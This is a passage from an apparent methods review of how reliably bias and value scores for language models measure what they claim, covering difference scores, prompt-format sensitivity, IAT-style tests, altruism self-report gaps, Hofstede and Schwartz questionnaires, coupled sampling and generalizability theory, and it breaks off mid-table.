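Most of what StereoSet measures in these models therefore has little to do with the group. Part of it is word frequency, since a word that is more common in books than its opposite tends to score higher. Pikuliak and colleagues proposed subtracting the control group's score, which gives the same kind of difference of differences:

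control-adjusted score = (stereotypical − opposite word, original group) − (stereotypical − opposite word, control group)

Its average was positive on all the StereoSet categories they tested, so there was some bias. But its direction matched the original score's on only 54–62% of items, and unrelated scores would match on about half.

The correction fixes what the score measures but is likely to make it less reliable, because the scores for the two groups correlate so strongly. Two sentences built from one template probably share some errors, which would limit the loss of reliability. But other quirks remain. Pikuliak and colleagues noticed that Slovak results about who knows how to do something often flipped when they changed the tense from present to past.

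### How consistently paraphrases rank stereotypes

Stepanova and colleagues tested the reliability of their corrected scores directly. The scores measured stereotypes, so reliable scores would rank the stereotypes in the same order of strength whichever wordings they used. They had two language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype, such as "Women chatter constantly" for "Women talk a lot", each with an opposite. They then split the paraphrases into random halves, ranked the stereotypes with each half and correlated the rankings. They repeated this 200 times for each model and language.

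The correlations averaged between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on which version of the score they used. Their recommended version measures how much knowing the group helps predict which of the two attributes follows. It ignores direction, runs from 0 to 1, and is roughly proportional to the square of the difference of differences. The boys-and-girls example scores only about 0.001. With this version, the correlation between halves was 0.680 in English and 0.563 in Chinese.

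Each half contains only half of the paraphrases, so these values understate the reliability of the full set. The standard correction is

full-length reliability = 2 × correlation between halves / (1 + correlation between halves)

This gives 0.81 for English and 0.72 for Chinese, or about 0.765 on average. Both are acceptable by the conventional threshold of 0.7. But suppose a researcher wants to know which stereotypes are much stronger in English than in Chinese. That requires subtracting one score from the other, and if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 and vary equally, then

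reliability of the difference = (0.765 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.53

The reliability of 0.53 assumes a correlation of 0.5. It would be 0.66 at a correlation of 0.3, and only 0.22 at 0.7. With a reliability of 0.53, nearly half of the variation in the differences between the languages would be noise.

The recommended score has another weakness in comparisons between languages, because squaring, like taking absolute values, stops errors from cancelling. If Chinese paraphrases gave more scattered results than English ones, the average Chinese score would rise even if the real associations were equally strong. Comparing the languages' average signed scores would avoid this.

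Across the 98 stereotypes available in all four languages, the model explained 4.4% of the variance in strength, the language 6.1% and the type of bias 10.4%. Almost 65% was unexplained, which includes lasting differences between individual stereotypes as well as noise. Because the model explained such a small share, a handful of stereotypes would be a poor basis for ranking models. The ranking here can still be reliable because each model's average covers 392 scores.

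Stepanova and colleagues found that many models had weaker stereotypes about regional groups in the other languages than in English, but almost no significant differences for gender. In Kumar's data, gender had the clearest drop. Both results could be right if a model's gender associations change direction between languages without getting weaker, since only Kumar's average takes direction into account. The results could also differ because the two studies used different items and mostly different models.

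### Prompts, formats and the ranking of models

For someone choosing between models, the model is the object of measurement. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models on 200 stereotyped statements and varied almost everything else about the prompt. They first asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five questions with the same meaning, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

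Some answers would have changed even without a new wording. On a smaller set of 320 combinations, Gan and colleagues compared three different wordings with three runs of one wording. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical ones. The difference of about 4 percentage points was significant when they resampled the 320 combinations. When they resampled models and statements separately, the interval included zero, so the effect might not hold for other models.

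The wording of the question affected the models' scores more than their ranking. Across the five questions, the share of stereotyped answers varied by 5 points for the most consistent model and 14 points for the least consistent. The models ranked in almost the same order on four of the five questions, and GPT-OSS 20B was the least biased on all five.

Changing the format of the task affected the ranking much more. Gan and colleagues rewrote the same statements in the style of four benchmarks, including BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 changed order at least once. Some of these were near-ties, but for five pairs there was strong evidence of opposite orders in different formats. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than Llama 3 70B in the BBQ format but 24 points more often in the CrowS-Pairs format.

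More repetitions will not show which of those models is more biased, because the formats test different things. In the BBQ version, the model chooses which person a question refers to, while in the CrowS-Pairs version it chooses which sentence sounds more natural. A model can choose a stereotyped sentence as more natural without endorsing the stereotype. In another test, Gan and colleagues had the models explain each forced choice. In 31.2% of responses, the model chose the stereotyped answer but gave an explanation that did not endorse the stereotype. The reverse happened in 3.0%.

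Details that should be irrelevant can also change models' answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Most models were acceptably consistent when the questions were rephrased, but many changed their answers when the response options appeared in reverse order.

### One prompt or many

An auditor with a limited budget can ask 200 questions with one prompt template or spread them over many. Gan and colleagues compared these strategies using responses they had already collected from 360 templates. The templates covered 18 conditions, which differed in the task, the role the model played, whose opinion the prompt mentioned or its tone. They treated the average over all 360 templates as the correct score, then simulated 10,000 audits of each type, with 200 responses per model:

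| Where the 200 responses come from | Average error in a model's score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 condition, 1 template | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| 4 conditions, 1 template each | 6.28 points | 12.1% |
| 9 conditions, 1 template each | 3.80 points | 8.1% |
| 18 conditions, 1 template each | 1.85 points | 5.7% |
| Random draws from everything | 1.86 points | 4.8% |

The audit with one template used all 200 statements, so its error came entirely from the choice of condition and template. A quirk of that template affects every answer, so more statements would not average it out. In the worst 2.5% of these audits, the average error was more than 51 points. Spreading the same number of responses over many prompts takes almost no extra work and removes most of this error. Simple random sampling did about as well as a careful plan that covered every condition.

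The correct score in this comparison is an equally weighted average over the prompts that Gan and colleagues wrote. Prompts from real users might produce a different average. The simulation therefore shows how well a small audit reproduces a large one, but not how well either measures a model's true bias.

### The word association test for language models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for models that only produce text. Instead of timing responses, they give the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and ask it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score runs from −1 to 1. Their formula contains a sum, but it is equivalent to a difference:

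score = share of Julia's words that are about weddings − share of Ben's words that are about weddings

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) uses a different formula, the share of wedding words that went to Julia minus the share of office words that did. Suppose there are seven words of each type, and Julia gets three wedding words and one office word. The first formula gives 3/4 − 4/10, or 0.35, and the second gives 3/7 − 1/7, or 0.29. The worked example from Bai and colleagues actually follows the second. The first formula also divides by zero when a model gives every word to the same person.

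There is strong evidence that the average score is above zero. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, first on a small scale and then, a few months later, with 33,600 prompts. They report bias on 19 of the stereotypes, but not always in the expected direction. On sexual orientation, it favoured gay people. Apsel and Jones count 15 stereotypes with a significant bias in the expected direction. Bai and colleagues' overall significance test treats the prompts as separate observations, which exaggerates the certainty, but later studies found similar results with other material. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof,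 Rosseel and colleagues (2026) found that models associate Dutch street slang with people from migrant backgrounds, as human participants did on an ordinary IAT. They caution that "implicit" refers to automatic thinking in people, but for models mainly describes an indirect way of asking.

There is less evidence on whether the test can rank models. Apsel and Jones ran it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

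| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |

Each average has a 95% interval of about ±0.05. The four scores without reasoning have a standard deviation of 0.076, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.9 for telling these families apart. That is encouraging, but the estimate comes from only four models and covers only repetitions of the same test with the same stereotypes.

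Turning on reasoning moved Claude from the most biased of the four to the second least biased, while Llama and Gemini hardly changed. For GPT, the comparison is between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The setting has a large, real effect that rerunning the test under one setting would never reveal. A ranking from this test therefore applies only to models used with the same reasoning settings.

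Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, stayed closer to the human test. Their models sorted single words into paired categories, such as "male and career" or "female and family", and the score was

accuracy with stereotypical pairings − accuracy with reversed pairings

For gender and career, the difference was 8.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5. The order was the same for gender and science, with differences of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points. Three models would fall in the same order twice by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence of a stable ranking. Cohen and Kincaid note that they did not test other wordings of the prompt.

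### Margins of error for system cards

Buyers are more likely to see a bias score in a developer's system card than in a research paper. Readers cannot work out the missing margin of error for Claude Sonnet 5's BBQ scores from its accuracy alone. When the question supplies the missing fact, an accurate model's bias score depends on its few mistakes. If the stereotype fits the right answer in half of the questions and every mistake names the wrong person, then

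standard error of the bias score ≈ 2 × √(number of mistakes) / number of questions

A model that makes 100 mistakes on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.4 points. A model with the same accuracy on 500 questions, or 10 mistakes, has a standard error of 1.3 points. A difference of 2.6 points between two such models, the size of the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, would be highly significant with 5,000 questions but could easily be chance with 500. Mistakes on questions built from the same template tend to occur together, which makes the real standard error larger. Developers could publish the number of questions, templates and mistakes next to each score so that readers can make this calculation. They would also have to run the benchmark with several versions of the instructions to show how much the score depends on the prompt.

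## Values scored as a gap between two measures

The gap between a model's stated values and its choices combines scores from two different tests, so the quirks of both affect the result. Even an ordinary questionnaire score can include a subtraction that readers don't notice.

### Professed and chosen altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models two tests of altruism. In the first, each model rated 15 statements about itself from 1 to 7, for example about how often it suggests giving spare money to charity. In the second, it chose between a self-interested and an altruistic option in 17 short scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Andric converted the average rating to a percentage and calculated

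calibration gap = self-reported altruism − share of altruistic choices

The models averaged 77.5% on the questionnaire and 65.6% in the scenarios, so the average gap was 11.9 points. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap" and recommends the measure as a standard alignment metric. A model counts as well-calibrated if its gap is within 5 points of zero, and as severely miscalibrated if it is more than 15 points away. Of the 24 models, five were well-calibrated, 18 had gaps above 5 points, and one had a gap below −5.

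The average gap is well supported, with a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval from 7.1 to 16.7. Both figures are based on the observed spread of the gaps, so they already include the measurement error in each gap. But all 24 models answered the same statements and scenarios, and different ones could produce a different average.

### How precisely the gap describes one model

The thresholds apply to individual models, and for these the paper gives no margin of error. One can rebuild the spread of the gaps from the published figures. Across models, self-report has a standard deviation of 10.5 points, choices have one of 8.8, and the two correlate at 0.36:

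standard deviation of the gap = √(10.5² + 8.8² − 2 × 0.36 × 10.5 × 8.8) ≈ 11 points

How much of this is noise depends on the reliability of the two scores, which Andric does not report. Suppose it is 0.8 for self-report and 0.5 for choices. The error variances are then about 22 and 39, which add up to half of the gap's variance of 121. The table also shows a more generous assumption. Both pairs of reliabilities are guesses, and the other rows follow from them if the errors are independent and normally distributed:

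| | Assumed reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 | Assumed reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the gap | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Standard error of one model's gap | 7.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Chance that a model with no true gap falls outside ±5 points | 52% | 39% |
| Chance of ordering a random pair of models correctly | 75% | 82% |
| Models whose gap is clearly above zero | 9 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

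A reliability of 0.5 is not an especially low estimate for the choices. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 16 scenarios asked three times each, although the paper describes 17. If those 48 answers varied like independent coin flips, each model's share would have a standard error of about 6.9 percentage points, and the reliability would be about 0.4. The real error could be smaller, because nearly all models may agree on some scenarios. It could be larger, because Andric used a setting with little randomness. The second and third answers to a scenario therefore probably add little information.

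If a model changes its answer to a single scenario all three times, its gap moves by about 6 points, enough to take it from zero to outside the "well-calibrated" band. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 missed the band by about half a point. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 8.7 points, and under either assumption its 95% interval includes values from all of the paper's categories. Both tests would need to be roughly five to nine times as long to narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

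The gap can probably still separate the most extreme models. Grok 4 Fast's gap was 33 points and GPT-4o's was 2, a difference of almost three standard errors even under the harsher assumption. But GPT-4o's gap was the closest to zero of the 24 results, so chance probably made it smaller. With a reliability of 0.50 and an average gap of 11.9 points, regression to the mean puts GPT-4o's expected true gap at about 7 points, which is outside the band.

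Averages by company can hide large gaps in opposite directions. Andric describes Meta's three models as moderately calibrated because their average gap is 7.8 points. Their individual gaps are −17.3, 18.0 and 22.7, and all three are severe by the paper's thresholds.

### Why the gap correlates with its own parts

A difference score usually correlates with the two scores used to calculate it, whether or not they have any interesting relationship. If r is the correlation between self-report and choices, then

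correlation of gap with self-report = (SD of self-report − r × SD of choices) / SD of gap

correlation of gap with choices = (r × SD of self-report − SD of choices) / SD of gap

where SD is the standard deviation. With Andric's figures, these correlations are about 0.67 and −0.45. A ranking by the gap is therefore partly a ranking by how highly models rate themselves. If self-report and choices had been completely unrelated, the gap would have correlated with choices even more strongly, at −0.64.

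This affects one of the paper's main plots, which has altruistic choices on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis. Altruistic models with small gaps fall in the ideal corner, and less altruistic models with large gaps fall in the "concerning" corner. Models tend to fall along a line between these corners because the same choices count positively on one axis and negatively on the other. A model that happens to get an unfavourable scenario has its measured altruism lowered by 6 points and its gap widened by 6 points, so noise moves it diagonally towards the concerning corner.

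Measurement error could account for most of the pattern. The covariance between the gap and the choices is about −44. If the choices have a reliability of 0.5, their measurement error contributes −39 of this, and the correlation between the true gap and the true choices is about −0.1. If the reliability is 0.7, that correlation is about −0.3. The plot is therefore weak evidence that more altruistic models describe themselves more accurately.

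Andric also argues that well-calibrated models behave more predictably, because the three best-calibrated ones varied less across scenarios than poorly calibrated ones. But the gap for one of those three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is only the fifth closest to zero. Gemini 3 Pro and gpt-oss-20b had slightly smaller gaps and made less altruistic choices, but Andric left them out of the comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, Andric lists Llama 3.1 8B as well-calibrated despite its gap of −17.3.

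Andric also plots self-report directly against choices, which avoids the built-in correlation. The correlation between the two is 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66. Andric acknowledges that 24 models are too few to rule out a relationship, but still concludes that what models say about their values doesn't predict what they will do. Under the assumed reliabilities, measurement error alone could have reduced a true correlation between 0.46 and 0.57 to the observed 0.36.

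### Whether a rating and a choice share a zero

A gap of zero means accurate self-description only if 70% on the questionnaire corresponds to 70% altruistic choices, which neither test guarantees. An average rating of 5.2 out of 7 becomes 70% after rescaling, but it is not a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option seven times out of ten. The rated statement may be that the model "sometimes" recommends sacrifices, which is compatible with recommending them in half of the scenarios or fewer.

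A model that ignores the content of every question could still show a gap of about 30 points. If it gives all 15 statements the highest rating, it scores 80% for altruism, because only three of them are reverse-scored. If it always picks option A in the scenarios, it scores about 50%, because Andric randomised the order of the options. Andric mentions a tendency to agree with positive statements as one possible cause of the gap. A questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements would largely remove this cause, because uniform agreement would then score about 50%.

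How often models choose the altruistic option also depends on which scenarios the researcher writes. In a pilot study that offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time. Removing that option forced the models to choose between extremes, so the average of 65.6% partly reflects how demanding those extremes were. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning and the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out. A model that recommends waiting loses altruism points, even though this may be the safer advice.

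A misalignment between the two measures can change how models are classified even if it doesn't change their ranking. If the questionnaire exaggerates every model's altruism by 10 points relative to the scenarios, subtracting 10 from every gap would reclassify all five "well-calibrated" models as underconfident and nine others as well-calibrated.

Andric similarly compares choices with a word-sorting test adapted from the Implicit Association Test. The word score runs from −1 to 1. Random answers average 0 on the word test and 50% on the choices. Mistral Nemo scored 0.96 on the words and chose the altruistic option 48% of the time, which the paper reports as a gap of 0.48 between knowing and doing. A model that answered both tests at random would have a gap of about −0.5, so a gap of zero has no clear meaning.

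The paper's recommendations include a better questionnaire that asks models to predict their behaviour. If a model first estimates the share of a set of scenarios in which it will choose the altruistic option, that estimate can be compared directly with the share in which it does, and a gap of zero means that the prediction was right. Researchers can also model the two scores separately, which avoids having to choose a common scale.

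*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) correlated the scores instead of subtracting them, which avoided the problem. Ten models took a standard values questionnaire and responded to 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts, in which each possible action expressed one of ten values. The correlation between a model's ratings of the ten values and how often it acted on them averaged 0.32 across models. For 47 people who took the same two tests, it was 0.41. Models may be inconsistent in much the same way as people, though a correlation across only ten values is a rough measure.

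Their results also show that a stated-minus-chosen gap would be a poor way to rank these models. Any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more across the ten values. Their questionnaire ratings differed more, so a ranking by the gap would depend almost entirely on the questionnaire.

### Value ratings centred on a respondent's mean

The questionnaire that Huang and colleagues used comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and security. Respondents rate how much they resemble the people in 40 short descriptions. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often centre the scores:

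centred score = average rating for one value − the respondent's average rating over all items

Suppose one model rates benevolence at 5.8 and averages 5.0 overall, while another rates it at 4.8 and averages 4.0. Subtracting each model's average gives both a centred score of 0.8. This removes a general tendency to agree, which is useful if that tendency has nothing to do with values. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring for a 21-item version of the questionnaire. Schwartz holds that people act on the relative importance of their values because they have to make trade-offs between them. The scoring manual for a later version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

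Centring adds less noise than most subtractions. In the 21-item version, most values have only two items. If rating errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average of two ratings has an error variance of 0.50. Centring reduces this to 0.45 because the value's own items are part of the overall average. But centring also removes any real difference in how strongly models endorse values in general. If the models differ mostly in this way, ranking them by centred scores can be less reliable than ranking them by raw scores.

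The centred scores also depend on each other. If a new wording raises both power ratings by 2 points, the average over 21 items rises by about 0.2, and the centred scores for the other nine values fall by the same amount even though their ratings did not change. A researcher might then report that the new wording made the model less benevolent. Even if ten raw scores were unrelated and equally variable, centring them on their mean would make every pair correlate at about −0.11.

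### Hofstede's cultural indices

Many studies of whether models have "Western" values use the Values Survey Module 2013, which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare countries. It has 24 questions with five answer options each, and four questions contribute to each of six indices. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) gives the manual's formula for power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power:

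power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7, and C is a constant the researcher chooses. Question 7 asks how important it is to be consulted by one's boss, and question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, report the same weights from the manual. All four weights are 35 for individualism, while indulgence has two weights of 35 and two of 40.

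These weights turn small errors into large ones. If each average answer has an independent standard error of 0.1 on the five-point scale, then

standard error of power distance = 0.1 × √(35² + 35² + 25² + 25²) ≈ 6.1 points

The same standard error of 0.1 in each average answer gives a standard error of 7 points for individualism and 7.5 for indulgence. A difference in power distance between two models would have a standard error of 8.6 points. An error of 0.1 can easily occur. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used 20 simulated respondents, the minimum that Hofstede's instructions allow. With 20 respondents, an average answer has a standard error of about 0.1 if a quarter of the answers are one step higher than the rest.

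An index can also depend heavily on one question. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that most differences between models' indices came from one or two questions per dimension. If rewording a question with a weight of 35 changes its score by half a point, the index changes by 17.5 points.

Among people, the questions do not form consistent scales. Gerlach and Eriksson analysed answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries and calculated Cronbach's alpha across countries. It was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. The subtractions may be part of the reason. If people in some countries rate everything as important, scores on two importance questions will rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. The country scores correlated only weakly with Hofstede's published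 ones, at 0.17 to 0.28. A model's index may therefore differ from a country's published score for reasons unrelated to culture.

The constant C also causes a problem when comparing models with countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) set every constant to zero, which is harmless when comparing models with each other. But Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that the constants behind the published country scores are unknown. Without them, nobody can tell how far a model's index is from a country's. A model could seem closest to the United States because of the constant alone.

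Asseri and Asseri solved this with another subtraction. They asked JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option, to answer as 12 Saudis and 12 matching Americans, then subtracted one group's indices from the other's. The constants cancel because they are the same for both groups. The difference in power distance was 37 points in English, compared with 55 in Hofstede's country scores. An error of a few points is tolerable in a difference of 37.

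Rerunning an identical request changed JEV's average answer by only about 0.03, or less than 2 points of power distance. Switching the questionnaire to Arabic reduced the Saudi–American difference from 37 to 26 points. Asseri and Asseri also tried eight versions of the request, and the overall difference between the two nationalities had the same direction in all of them. On long-term orientation, however, the Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than the American ones, while Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points higher than his American one. This discrepancy came largely from answers about national pride and doing a service to a friend.

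### Changing the wording and the order of the answers

Some value questionnaires give quite stable results. Huang and colleagues used five versions of the instructions and found that scores on the values questionnaire had a standard deviation of 9.3% of their average, or almost 0.4 points for an average rating of 4. The figure for choices in the dilemmas was 2.5%. English and Chinese versions of the questionnaire gave almost the same profile of ten values, with correlations of at least 0.954 for every model.

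These high correlations describe the order of the values within one model. Nearly all models rate benevolence above power, so even profiles from two different models usually correlated above 0.85 in this study. The correlation of 0.954 between languages is only somewhat higher, and it doesn't show that the Chinese questionnaire would rank the ten models on benevolence in the same order as the English one.

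Two established versions of Schwartz's questionnaire agree less well. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on the 40-item and 21-item versions, presenting each with the rating scale in both directions and averaging the results. The two versions' rankings of the ten values correlated at 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.42 to 0.94 across models. The average is acceptable by conventional standards, but for the least consistent models, the choice of questionnaire could change which values seem most important.

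Averaging over both directions matters because reversing the rating scale affects many models more than rewording does. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that after rewording, most of its 17 models kept their answers about as consistently as a comparison group of 150 people did. But with the scale reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on a sexism questionnaire, about the rate expected from random answers on a five- or six-point scale.

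*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems using 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The models' preferred answers often changed with the prompt's style, the order of the options or their labels, regardless of whether the answers were measured from probabilities or generated text. Larger models' answers changed less. Models that were sensitive to the prompt's style also tended to be sensitive to the options, so averaging over prompts while keeping the options in one order leaves much of the error.

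Subtracting a model's choice score from its self-report score does not remove such errors. Andric randomised the order of the two options in each scenario but does not describe doing the same for the rating scale. If a model tends to pick high numbers, or whichever end of the scale comes first, that tendency shifts its self-report without affecting its choices.

Even stable answers may reflect a model's way of answering questionnaires more than the value being measured. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from personality to conspiracy beliefs. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' standardised scores. It seems to reflect partly how readily models attribute inner experiences to themselves and partly how far they give socially desirable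 answers. However, these and the other item properties that human raters judged explained only 22.1% of the differences between items. A model's self-reported altruism could easily contain some of the same tendency, which repeating the questionnaire would not remove.

The wording of the items can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Song and colleagues rewrote a personality questionnaire so that its items no longer named the traits they measured. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. The traits then explained 24% of the variation in a model's answers, down from 49%. For the values questionnaire, the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance. An estimate of self-report reliability based on agreement between items may therefore be too high for predicting behaviour.

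Questionnaire scores generally correlate weakly with behaviour. Shen and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with the same models' ratings of concrete actions and mostly found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Song and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real user questions. Human raters had already linked the replies to particular values. The resulting rankings of values correlated at only about 0.3 with the questionnaire rankings.

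That figure could be low because the measure of behaviour is too noisy to correlate well with anything, so it doesn't by itself show that the questionnaires are wrong. The models' scores for replies linked to the same value were hardly more alike than scores for replies grouped at random. People's ratings of the same replies did show some structure, though, so the replies are not meaningless.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that models with lower sexism scores on a questionnaire tended to write recommendation letters with more gender-stereotyped language, and models with lower racism scores tended to recommend neighbourhoods less equally to Black and white users. The difference between two scores is more reliable when they are negatively correlated, so the gap between a model's sexism score and the stereotyping in its letters could rank these models quite consistently,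 even though the questionnaire alone ranks them in roughly the wrong order.

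## Alternatives to the raw difference

Researchers can collect the two scores in a way that cancels more of the error, or analyse the same scores differently, rather than rely on the raw gap. Better data collection helps answer all three questions about a gap: how large it is in one model, whether its average differs from zero, and how models rank. Most statistical methods help with only one or two of these, and some replace the gap with a different quantity.

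### Shared items, wordings and judges

The simplest improvement is to use the same items for both groups. Any difficulty that lowers both scores then cancels out of the difference. This takes little effort when a researcher can swap a name in a prompt, but the item must still make sense after the swap, and a question about pregnancy might not.

Audits of real people normally can't compare groups on the same items, because each person belongs to one group. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) proposes a workaround for medical images, in which a generative model redraws every patient's image as if the patient belonged to a given group, and the auditor averages the classifier's outputs over all the redrawn images. Suppose a test set has 1,100 patients, of whom 100 belong to group B, and the classifier flags 80% of group B. Using all 1,100 patients would reduce the standard error of that figure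 from 4.0 percentage points to about 1.2, plus some noise from the redrawing. The method assumes that the generative model correctly represents how the groups differ. If it doesn't, the estimate will be biased, and adding patients will reduce its standard error but not the bias.

Using many wordings helps most with the ranking and can take almost no extra resources, as Gan and colleagues' simulated audits showed. The wordings must all mean the same thing, and a counterfactual swap still needs harmless paraphrases as a baseline.

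If a judge scores free-text answers, the same judge should score both sides, so that any constant offset in its scores cancels, though offsets that vary from answer to answer do not. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, and 33.4% came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others. The other 32.2% came from how particular models scored particular calls, including random noise. Subtracting one model's score for a call from its score for another would remove the consistent differences between models, but not the noise or that model's deviations on particular calls.

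Using several judges averages out some of those reactions. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotate through a panel of judges and send each answer to only one, which needs no more judge calls than using the same judge throughout. They ranked five models on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, with five judge calls per question. A single judge chose a different best model from the full panel in 51% of simulated evaluations, and rotation reduced this to 20%.

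To measure a gap between two groups, a researcher could have one judge score both halves of each pair and assign different pairs to different judges. Each judge's offset would cancel within the pair, and differences in how judges treat the two groups would average out across pairs, but a prejudice shared by all the judges would remain. Hardy and Kim (2026) give reason to worry about shared errors in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 language models rate mathematics lessons and found that the models agreed with each other more than with trained observers. Combining the models' ratings weakened their match with the pupils' learning gains.

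### Coupled sampling

A language model chooses each token by combining its probabilities with random numbers. Two answers normally use different random numbers, so they can differ by luck alone. Coupled sampling reuses the same random numbers for both. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, show that

variance of coupled difference = variance of independent difference − 2 × covariance of the coupled scores

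Suppose a model says "hire" 60% of the time for a man's name and 50% of the time for a woman's. With 100 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the two methods give:

| | Independent sampling | Coupled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difference in hiring | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 7.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Expected flip rate | 50% | 10% |

Coupling makes the estimated difference more precise without changing its expected value. It does change the expected flip rate, which under independent sampling mostly reflects how undecided the model is. Win rates between models change for a similar reason. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which coupling changes the ranking of three models even with unlimited samples, so researchers should not mix win rates from coupled and independent sampling.

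For a yes-or-no answer, a researcher who can see the probabilities can subtract 50% from 60% directly, with no sampling noise. Coupling is more useful for longer answers. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two Llama models on computer science questions, coupling reached the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was as large as 75% for very similar models and close to zero for very different ones. Their method also requires the models to share the same token vocabulary. A counterfactual swap always meets this requirement because one model gives both answers.

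*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies coupling to swaps. Two small models generated fictional census records, then regenerated the rest of each record after a change of sex or race, using the original random numbers. In the records from Llama 3 8B, men and women had the same median income. But changing a man to a woman usually lowered the person's income or left it the same, and changing a woman to a man usually raised it or left it the same. Comparing the two medians would have missed this effect.

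Coupling works less well once the two answers diverge. In another test, the researchers changed a fictional captain's name from Lyra to Maeve, and the story began the same way but ended differently. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes a similar problem in epidemic simulations, where one extra infection uses up random numbers and every later event receives different ones. A simulation can avoid this by attaching each random number to a particular event, but two different paragraphs have no obvious matching events. Sharing random numbers also reduces the variance only when it makes the two scores rise and fall together. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives an example, for a method of training AI agents, in which sharing them does not reduce it.

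Researchers also need control over the model's sampling, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Coupling is therefore most practical for developers and people who test open models. It makes estimates of individual and average gaps more precise, but improves the ranking only if sampling noise is a large part of the error.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory uses methods from the analysis of variance to separate the sources of error that classical test theory combines into one term (Brennan, 1992, *Generalizability Theory*). It estimates how much error comes from each source, so researchers know which one to reduce.

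The researcher begins with a pilot in which every model answers every pair of items in every wording. Each combination gives one gap. The analyst divides the variance of these gaps into variance components, then uses the components to predict how reliable other designs would be:

reliability of the gap = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mi/I + σ²mw/W + σ²res/(I × W))

Here I is the number of items and W is the number of wordings. σ²m is the variance of the models' true gaps. σ²mi measures how much models differ in their responses to particular items, and σ²mw does the same for wordings. σ²res is the remaining variance, including sampling noise.

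Suppose these components are 4 for models, 400 for model-by-item, 9 for model-by-wording and 100 for the residual. With 100 items and one wording, the reliability is 4/(4 + 4 + 9 + 1), or 0.22. Other designs give:

| Design | Pairs of answers per model | Standard error for comparing models | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one wording | 100 | 3.7 | 0.22 |
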